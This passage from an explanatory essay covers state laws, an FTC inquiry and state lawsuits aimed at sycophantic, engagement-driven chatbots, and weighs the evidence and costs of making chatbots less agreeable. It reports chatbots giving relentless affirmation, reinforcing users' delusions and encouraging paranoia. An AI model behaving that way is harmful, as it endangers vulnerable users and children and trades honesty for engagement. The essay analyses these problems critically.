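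An early draft of SB 243 would also have restricted unpredictably timed rewards, which encourage people to keep coming back. Legislators removed that provision, the part of the bill most directly concerned with dependence.

These laws would have done little for the people in the best-known cases. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Raine to help more than 100 times, so a duty to refer users to crisis services might not have changed much. Brooks already knew he was talking to a chatbot. Character.AI told its users that everything its characters said was made up, and Setzer became attached anyway. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labelling a reply as coming from an AI lowered people's trust in it without reducing its influence.

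Referral also comes late in a delusional spiral. Brinsa, writing about Lines's lawsuit in *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow*, argues that a crisis banner can't undo weeks of reinforcement, and that a safeguard has to detect where a conversation is heading and stop the chatbot from taking part in the delusion. Neither state law requires such a safeguard.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test the chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The orders were part of an industry study, so they did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

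On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (AsiaOne, 2026) also reports allegations that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia.

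Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects that, whether or not Florida wins, other plaintiffs will use the suit as a model and lawmakers will learn from it which chatbot features they might prohibit.

Oregon's complaint comes closest to blaming the chatbots' agreeableness. Legal Reader's *Oregon Sues OpenAI for Endangering Child and Misleading Parents* quotes the state as saying that OpenAI "released sycophantic chatbots" and describing a product built to win children's trust and "provide relentless affirmation". The state blames the harm on a "frictionless, affirming" design that keeps minors engaged. It accuses OpenAI of unlawful trade practices, negligence and creating a public nuisance, and asks the court to order changes to OpenAI's internal policies. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was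 committed to working with states on industry-wide policies.

Consumer law lets the states avoid some of the difficulty the families face. A state can argue that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and it doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death or decide whether the chatbot agreed with users or persuaded them. But if the states win that way, the remedy might be more honest marketing rather than a less sycophantic chatbot.

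### Evidence that such measures work, and their costs

Nobody has shown that any of these laws has reduced harm. Companies' first annual reports to California under SB 243 are not due until July 2027, and they will count referrals to crisis services, not recoveries or deaths. The courts have not yet decided the states' claims.

The evidence for changing the chatbots themselves is better. Newer models from some companies endorse delusions far less often in tests, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a less relationship-seeking chatbot would leave fewer people wanting something they no longer enjoy. But no one has measured a fall in suicides, hospital admissions or lasting delusions among users in either case.

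Less agreeable chatbots have drawbacks too. Naveed and Fain found that users tend to rate disagreement lower, and some of the ChatGPT subscribers who protested the loss of GPT-4o had presumably lost a harmless comfort. Other users may move to companion apps or to open models they can run without any company's safeguards, so strict rules for the largest companies could send the most attached users to the least careful products.

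Chatbots that look for signs of illness will also misjudge healthy people. Suppose a system correctly flags 90 per cent of users who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. At OpenAI's weekly rate, about 70 of every 100,000 users would show signs, and the system would flag 63 of them. It would also flag about 1,000 others, so roughly 16 of every 17 flagged users would show no signs.

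How much those mistakes matter depends on what the chatbot does next. Telling a novelist that she may be psychotic would insult her and might teach her to hide things from her doctor as well as from the chatbot. Asking what else could explain an odd coincidence, or declining to call an idea historic, would do her very little harm. A company could make that second kind of reply its normal practice for everyone, without working out who is ill.
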